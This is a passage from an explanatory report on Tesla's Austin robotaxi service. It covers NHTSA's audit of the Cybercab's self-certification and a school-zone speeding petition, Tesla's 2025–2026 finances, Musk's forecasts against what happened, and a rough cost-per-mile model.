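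NHTSA contacted Tesla one day after the service opened in June 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Videos had shown one robotaxi using the wrong lane and others speeding. On 1 July the head of the agency's defects office sent Tesla a letter asking, among other things, about the size of its fleet. Agency staff also sought a ride in the cars that month.

Tesla answered in meetings at the end of July and asked NHTSA to keep its response confidential. No public version was available when Bloomberg's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025) appeared on 7 August. Neither side seems to have announced an outcome since, so it is unclear whether the agency was satisfied or is still looking into the matter.

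### The audit of the Cybercab

The Model Y has all the usual controls, so certifying it as a robotaxi raised few new questions. The Cybercab has no pedals, steering wheel or mirrors, but Tesla certified that it meets every applicable federal standard and put it into service in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit of that certification the same day.

NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the agency will examine the process and technical data Tesla relied on to certify the Cybercab. The agency also wants to know how far the certification depended on deciding that some standards don't apply to the car. For example, Tesla might argue that a rule about brake pedals can't apply to a car that has none, and NHTSA could answer that the rule requires a pedal.

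Amazon's Zoox, which also makes a robotaxi without ordinary controls, certified its own vehicle in 2022. Two years later, three NHTSA employees inspected it in Las Vegas, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. They found apparent violations of eight standards, including those for brake pedals, mirrors, windshield wipers and defoggers. The missing steering wheel was not among the violations because the agency had changed its rules in 2022.

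Zoox later asked NHTSA for permission and got it in July 2026. Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, contrasts this with Tesla's decision to certify the Cybercab itself. The Zoox inspection suggests Tesla may have trouble defending that decision, though the two vehicles differ and NHTSA may now interpret its standards differently.

NHTSA has also begun work on eight new rules to update the standards, including ones on brake pedals, wipers and mirrors, but the existing standards apply until it finishes, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026). Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) points out that Tesla and the Trump administration both want fewer regulatory barriers and may differ mainly on timing. If NHTSA finishes the new rules before the audit, the audit may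 matter much less for future Cybercabs, though NHTSA could still find that Tesla wrongly certified the ones already on the road.

Investors reacted badly to the news at first, and Tesla's stock fell nearly 6% the day after the launch. The company did not respond to a request for comment from Fortune (2026). But the audit has not stopped the rollout, which reached Dallas in November.

The audit appears to still be open. An adverse finding could also cause trouble for Tesla in Texas, where the company has declared that its driving system complies with federal safety standards. Tesla might argue that mirrors and pedals are not part of the driving system, and the wording of the Texas law partly allows that argument.

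### The school-zone petition

On 23 September 2026 NHTSA received a petition asking it to investigate whether Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied links to three videos. On 9 October the agency opened a file covering an estimated 1,000 Model Ys and Cybercabs. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes or injuries connected with the complaint.

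NHTSA has agreed to evaluate the petition and must then decide whether to grant it and investigate. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) already calls this early stage a probe.

Three videos are too few to show how often the cars speed near schools. The software may fail to recognize when a lower limit is in force, since these limits often apply only at certain hours. Or it may recognize the limit and follow faster traffic anyway, as White found on ordinary streets. Tesla's argument for matching the traffic is weaker near a school, where the limit is meant to protect children on foot. NHTSA does not appear to have decided whether to grant the petition.

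## What the service is worth to Tesla

Robotaxi earns Tesla very little so far. At early December's rate of 1.6 million miles a week, fares probably come to between $50 million and $100 million a year, while Tesla's revenue in the four quarters to September 2026 was about $103.6 billion. But Tesla's market value was about $1.6 trillion in May, more than five times that of any other carmaker, and Reuters attributed much of it to investors' belief that a vast robotaxi fleet was coming soon.

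### From electric cars to robots

In October 2024 someone asked Musk when buyers could expect an ordinary $25,000 electric car. "We're not making a non-Robotaxi," he answered, according to the technology news site The Information. Tesla has since shut down the Model S and Model X production lines in Fremont, California, and is replacing them with lines for Optimus, its humanoid robot, according to Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026).

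Most of the figures below come from that update and Xinhua's *Tesla's Q3 net profit falls 43 pct* (2026). The latest quarter's research spending comes from 苏 (2026), *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, an article from Tencent's technology news desk.

| Quarter | Cars delivered | Revenue | Research and development | Operating income | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 497,099 | $28.1bn | $1.63bn | $1.62bn | $2.25bn |
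| Q4 2025 | 418,227 | $24.9bn | $1.78bn | $1.41bn | $2.39bn |
| Q1 2026 | 358,023 | $22.4bn | $1.95bn | $0.94bn | $2.49bn |
| Q2 2026 | 480,126 | $28.2bn | $2.37bn | $0.40bn | $5.79bn |
| Q3 2026 | 486,532 | $28.0bn | $2.76bn | $0.72bn | $4.73bn |

In June 2026, Insurance Journal described Tesla's car business as in a multiyear decline, but sales have been better than that since spring. Compared with a year earlier, deliveries rose 25% in the second quarter and fell 2% in the third, but still beat analysts' third-quarter forecasts by about 25,000 cars, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results*.

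Weak car sales therefore don't explain why profits fell in 2026. In the third quarter, operating income was $0.9 billion lower than a year before, while research spending was $1.1 billion higher. Tesla also earned $300 million less from selling regulatory credits to other carmakers. Net income in the second quarter was $1.1 billion, but finance chief Vaibhav Taneja said on the July earnings call that this included a $1 billion gain on Tesla's stake in SpaceX, Musk's rocket company (transcript in AllMind, 2026).

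Capital spending has grown even faster. It totaled $8.5 billion in 2025, including the $1.5 billion that *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) lists for the first quarter of that year. In July Taneja expected more than $25 billion in 2026 and further increases for two or three years, and said Tesla was arranging to borrow up to $30 billion. The money is for Cybercab and Optimus production, AI computing, solar panels and chips, among other things. Musk also wants a chip factory that could cost as much as $119 billion.

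In October Tesla cut its 2026 spending forecast to $20 billion. Taneja credited more efficient spending, but Haris Khurshid, chief investment officer of Karobaar Capital, asked whether Tesla had only moved the spending to later quarters or whether the robotaxi and Optimus businesses were well behind schedule (财联社, *特斯拉Q3财报*, 2026, a Chinese financial news report). Tesla had spent $13 billion by the end of September, so to reach even the lower forecast it would have to spend $7 billion in the fourth quarter, more than in any quarter so far.

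Optimus is further from earning money than the robotaxis are. Musk has predicted that it could eventually bring in more than $10 trillion in revenue (Fortune, 2025), about 100 times Tesla's current revenue. Production had started in Fremont by October 2026. Musk thought it would take at least another year to reach one million robots a year, and he had warned in July that output would grow slowly at first because every part is new.

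In May 2026, Tesla's market value was more than 400 times its net income of $3.9 billion for the four quarters to March. A carmaker with flat revenue would be worth far less, so the price only makes sense if investors expect Tesla's new businesses to become enormous.

### Musk's forecasts and what happened

Musk has encouraged those expectations with forecasts, most of them with dates. Insurance Journal reported his forecasts for half the population and for 500 cars in Austin, and Dnistran reported the one for 1,000 cars.

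| Date of forecast | Forecast | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Missed and still far off, with about 1,840 registered in Texas |
| April 2025 | Millions of Teslas driving fully autonomously in the second half of 2026 | Almost certain to miss |
| 2025 | 1,000 cars within months of the launch | Missed, then reached late, by November 2026 |
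| July 2025 | Autonomous rides for about half the US population by the end of 2025 | Missed and not yet reached |
| October 2025 | "500 or more" cars in the Austin area by the end of 2025 | Missed, then probably reached in autumn 2026 |
| January 2026 | Dozens of major cities by the end of 2026 | Almost certain to miss, with eight metropolitan areas in November |

No official count for Austin alone shows whether the 500-car forecast was right, but Tesla had more than 300 Cybercabs there in October, plus Model Ys, and the fleet has grown a good deal since.

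The forecast about half the population was the least realistic. Only about a tenth of Americans live in the metropolitan areas where Tesla now runs cars without monitors, and many of them are outside the service areas.

When Tesla has reached the fleet sizes Musk forecast, it has done so about a year late. That is a much better record than his 2019 forecast would suggest, but a year's delay is expensive when the company is building factories to meet the schedule. Musk did qualify some of the forecasts, as in July 2025, when he called the half-population figure a goal that depended on regulators.

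### What a mile costs

Tesla hasn't published its cost per robotaxi mile. Wang Haojun, Pony.ai's finance chief, told National Business Daily that people pay too much attention to the cost of the car and its driving system. He said that charging, insurance, maintenance, parking, mobile data, ground crews and remote staff also make up a large share of the total, and that a company gains little by cutting only the vehicle cost or only the operating costs.

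A rough estimate for a Cybercab can use the distance Tesla's cars seem to average, about 1,240 miles a week, or 64,500 a year. The estimate here takes the car's price as the $29,990 that Tesla plans to charge customers, which may differ from what it costs to build. For wages, it uses the $23 an hour that ride-hail drivers earned in 2025. The car's lifespan and its electricity, insurance and repair costs are assumptions.

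| Cost | Basis | Cents per mile driven |
|---|---|---|
| Car | $29,990 over 300,000 miles, with no resale value | 10 |
| Electricity | 0.25 kilowatt-hours a mile at 16 cents each | 4 |
| Cleaning | 20 minutes a day | 4 |
| Remote staff | 135 people for 1,300 cars, as thinly staffed as Waymo | 8 |
| Insurance | $8,000 a year | 12 |
| Repairs, tires, parking and data | Assumed | 10 |
| Total | | 48 |

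The insurance figure is the most uncertain. Tesla's cars without monitors had about one reported crash every 83,000 miles through September. If the average crash cost $5,000, that would come to six cents a mile, leaving another six for injury claims and the insurer's costs. A single serious injury could cost far more. Garrett Nelson, an analyst at the research firm CFRA, told Bloomberg that the potential liability from getting safety wrong was "enormous".

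Passengers pay only for the miles they ride, so those miles also have to cover the cost of driving empty:

cost per paid mile = cost per mile driven ÷ share of miles with a passenger

Waymo's cars drive about 7.8 miles for every paid ride. If its rides average 4.5 miles, as Tesla's did on launch day in 2025, about 40% of its miles are driven without a passenger. If Tesla's share is the same, its cost of 48 cents per mile driven works out to 80 cents per paid mile (48 ÷ 0.6).

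Only rough fare figures are available. At launch, Tesla charged a flat $4.20, or about 94 cents a mile for a 4.5-mile ride. At that price, a Cybercab would make a profit of 14 cents per paid mile, before research, administration and card fees. In the next table, one assumption changes at a time.

| Change | Cost per paid mile | Profit or loss at a 94-cent fare |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.80 | 14-cent profit |
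| Half of all miles are empty | $0.96 | 2-cent loss |
| Each car drives half as far each week | $1.20 | 26-cent loss |
| The car costs $120,000 | $1.30 | 36-cent loss |
| A paid monitor rides in every car | $2.72 | $1.78 loss |

The safety monitor has by far the largest effect on whether a ride makes money. In June 2025, when every car had one, Tesla was almost certainly losing money on each ride, whatever its other costs were. Removing the monitors made a profit possible, but only if the cars stay busy. A car that sits in a depot for half the week costs twice as much per mile in insurance, cleaning and remote staff as one that runs all week.

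Tesla can shorten waits by keeping more cars idle, but idle cars earn nothing. A larger fleet eases this tradeoff because shorter drives to pick up riders also mean fewer empty miles.

Tesla could also raise its fares. A human driver who earns $23 an hour costs $1.92 per paid mile on the same assumptions about speed and empty driving, before the ride-hailing company takes its share. If Tesla doubled its launch fare to $1.88 per mile, it could still charge less than Uber in many cases, and its profit would rise from 14 cents to $1.08 per paid mile. The fare affects profit more than any cost except the monitor's pay.

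Without a driver to pay, Tesla may have made a little money even on the 70-minute detour in September. At 20 miles an hour, the car would have covered about 23 miles at a cost of about $11, and the fare was $20. Tesla would have made much more by finishing the trip in ten minutes and picking up someone else.

Depots add little to these costs. The planned car wash and chargers in Austin should cost more than $2 million. If they served 300 cars for ten years, they would add about one cent a mile, not counting staff and land. Tesla has also filed plans for a Cybercab wash in Las Vegas and private charging stations in Chandler and Mesa, near Phoenix, to prepare for opening service in both cities. On the July call, Taneja said Tesla's spending on robotaxi infrastructure was still "marginal".

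### Waymo's more expensive cars

The $120,000 in the table is a guess at what a car with Waymo's sensors might cost, since Waymo doesn't publish a price. Each extra $10,000 adds about 3.3 cents per mile driven, or 5.6 cents per paid mile.

On these assumptions, Tesla's cheaper car saves it about 50 cents per paid mile. That is a large advantage if the two companies compete on price, and Tesla's fares in San Francisco were already lower than Waymo's. But Waymo could make money at the higher fare of $1.88. Waymo may also be able to charge more than Tesla as long as its cars arrive sooner, as they did in Austin in the spring.

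Waymo's losses are hard to compare with Tesla's because neither Alphabet nor Tesla reports a separate profit or loss for its robotaxi business. Alphabet includes Waymo's results in Other Bets, a group of newer businesses that together lose money. Both companies are also spending heavily on research and on new cities, so a loss today is weak evidence of whether an established service would be profitable.

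People in Austin book a Waymo through Uber, which presumably keeps part of the fare. In July, a Bank of America analyst asked whether Tesla would consider a similar arrangement to keep its cars busier. Musk said Tesla would run everything itself and expected more demand than it could serve. That much demand was plausible when the fleet was tiny. With well over a thousand cars, Tesla could struggle to find enough riders outside busy hours, and the example above shows how that would affect costs.

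### What investors are betting on

A rough calculation shows how big the service would have to become. Reuters' comparison implies that any other carmaker was worth at most about $320 billion in May. If Tesla's existing businesses were worth that much, investors were paying almost $1.3 trillion for everything else. At 25 times annual profit, everything else would have to earn $51 billion a year to justify that price.

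A Cybercab in the example drives about 38,700 paid miles a year. At the launch fare, it would make a profit of $5,400, and Tesla would need more than nine million of them to justify its 2026 share price. At double that fare, it would make about $42,000, and Tesla would need 1.2 million, roughly the million robotaxis that Musk promised for 2020. Tesla would need fewer if Optimus supplied much of the profit.

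Optimistic investors think Tesla can get there because it builds its own cars. Analysts at the Chinese investment bank CICC, cited by National Business Daily, also attribute Tesla's low cost per car to its factories and camera-only design. Tesla has installed enough capacity to make more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year. At the mileage assumed here, each would wear out in under five years, so this capacity could sustain a fleet of about 580,000.

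Growth since the summer has strengthened their case. In July Musk said the robotaxis' mileage was rising by more than 10% a week. From mid-October to early December it rose by about 18% a week. Tesla rarely beats Musk's figures, but it beat this one for at least a few weeks. A fleet can't grow that fast for long.

An analyst from Wells Fargo asked on the same call why Tesla, with only dozens of cars, kept adding cities instead of filling Austin first. Elluswamy answered that Tesla wanted to prove that its software worked in many places with little effort for each. Taneja added that a small fleet let the company fix operational problems before they grew. Both reasons are sensible, but spreading a few dozen cars across several cities also lengthened waits in each.

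Sceptics focused mainly on the pace of the expansion. After Tesla's first-quarter results, several analysts told Reuters that it was slower than they had expected. In June Nelson called the fleet "well short of even our very bearish outlook". Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo who specializes in autonomous technology, expected Tesla to keep relying on "crutches" for some time. He wanted Waymo to have a competitor but thought Tesla hadn't yet shown it was one.

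Nelson's complaint about the fleet's size no longer holds, now that the fleet is many times larger, but the doubts about money remain. Musk has said that the robotaxi business won't be profitable before 2027. Even with a profit of $1.08 per paid mile, Tesla would earn only about $54 million a year at early December's mileage, which is less than it spends on research in two days.

Tesla's shares had fallen almost 17% in 2026 by the time it reported its second-quarter results, according to *Earnings at Musk's Tesla fall as spending on research cuts into profit* (Veiga, 2026). The robotaxis alone can't explain the decline, since profits were also falling.

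Tesla also earns money from the software by selling it to drivers. It had 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions in September, 67% more than a year earlier, and more than three-quarters of its new cars in North America came with one. (Tesla's count includes people who paid for FSD upfront.) Musk says self-driving is the biggest reason people want a Tesla. If the robotaxis in Austin persuade more drivers to pay for FSD, the service may already be worth more to Tesla as advertising than it earns in fares.

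### Cars that belong to customers

Tesla's most ambitious plan is to let owners add their own cars to the service. In 2019, Musk promised this would happen in 2020, and in July 2025 he said he was confident it would happen in 2026.

In the example, the car accounts for only 10 of the 48 cents a mile, and Tesla would have to pay owners at least that much to use their cars. Using customers' cars would therefore do little to reduce the cost of a ride, but Tesla would not have to buy the fleet itself. A million Cybercabs at $29,990 each would cost $30 billion, 50% more than all of Tesla's planned capital spending for 2026.

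Tesla has given two dates for a start. On the October earnings call, Elluswamy said "somewhere around Q2 next year", meaning the second quarter of 2027. Reports differ on what he meant. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) describes the statement as an answer about when customers' cars could drive unsupervised. *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet* (Mehrotra, 2026) treats it as the date when the first customers' Model Ys would join the service. A car would need to be able to drive unsupervised to join the service, but Tesla could offer either option without the other.

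On 16 November, an Uber driver in Austin posted that he would gladly let his Model Y do the work. "Coming soon," Musk replied. "If things go well, may start trials next month." Schock (2026), in *Tesla*, points out that a December trial would be about half a year earlier than Elluswamy's date and that Tesla hasn't explained the difference. The two dates are compatible if Tesla plans a small trial in December and a wider launch in spring. Tesla had no official program with published terms in mid-November, and no trial appears to have begun by early December.

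Tesla hasn't said how it would divide the fare with owners or who would insure the cars. It has acknowledged that cars with its older computer, Hardware 3, can't run unsupervised FSD, so they can't take part. Lambert notes that shareholders ranked a question about free upgrades for those cars fifth before the October call, and that Tesla skipped it while answering less popular ones. In July Musk had said that upgrading them would make financial sense "at some point".

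Customers may get to own a Cybercab before unsupervised FSD is available to them. Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of engineering, said in October that Tesla was trying to deliver some to customers by the end of the year, though every Cybercab built so far was going to its own fleet. In *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, Dow (2026) asked what a buyer would do with one if unsupervised FSD wasn't due until mid-2027.

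Tesla has said so far that the Cybercab will drive itself only in certain mapped zones, much like the robotaxis. Tesla opened orders to selected buyers in November, and Musk said at the shareholder meeting on 3 December that it would sell "a few" that month, according to Levin's *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says*. The car costs $29,990, and owners will also have to pay $299 a month for the still unfinished software it needs to move.
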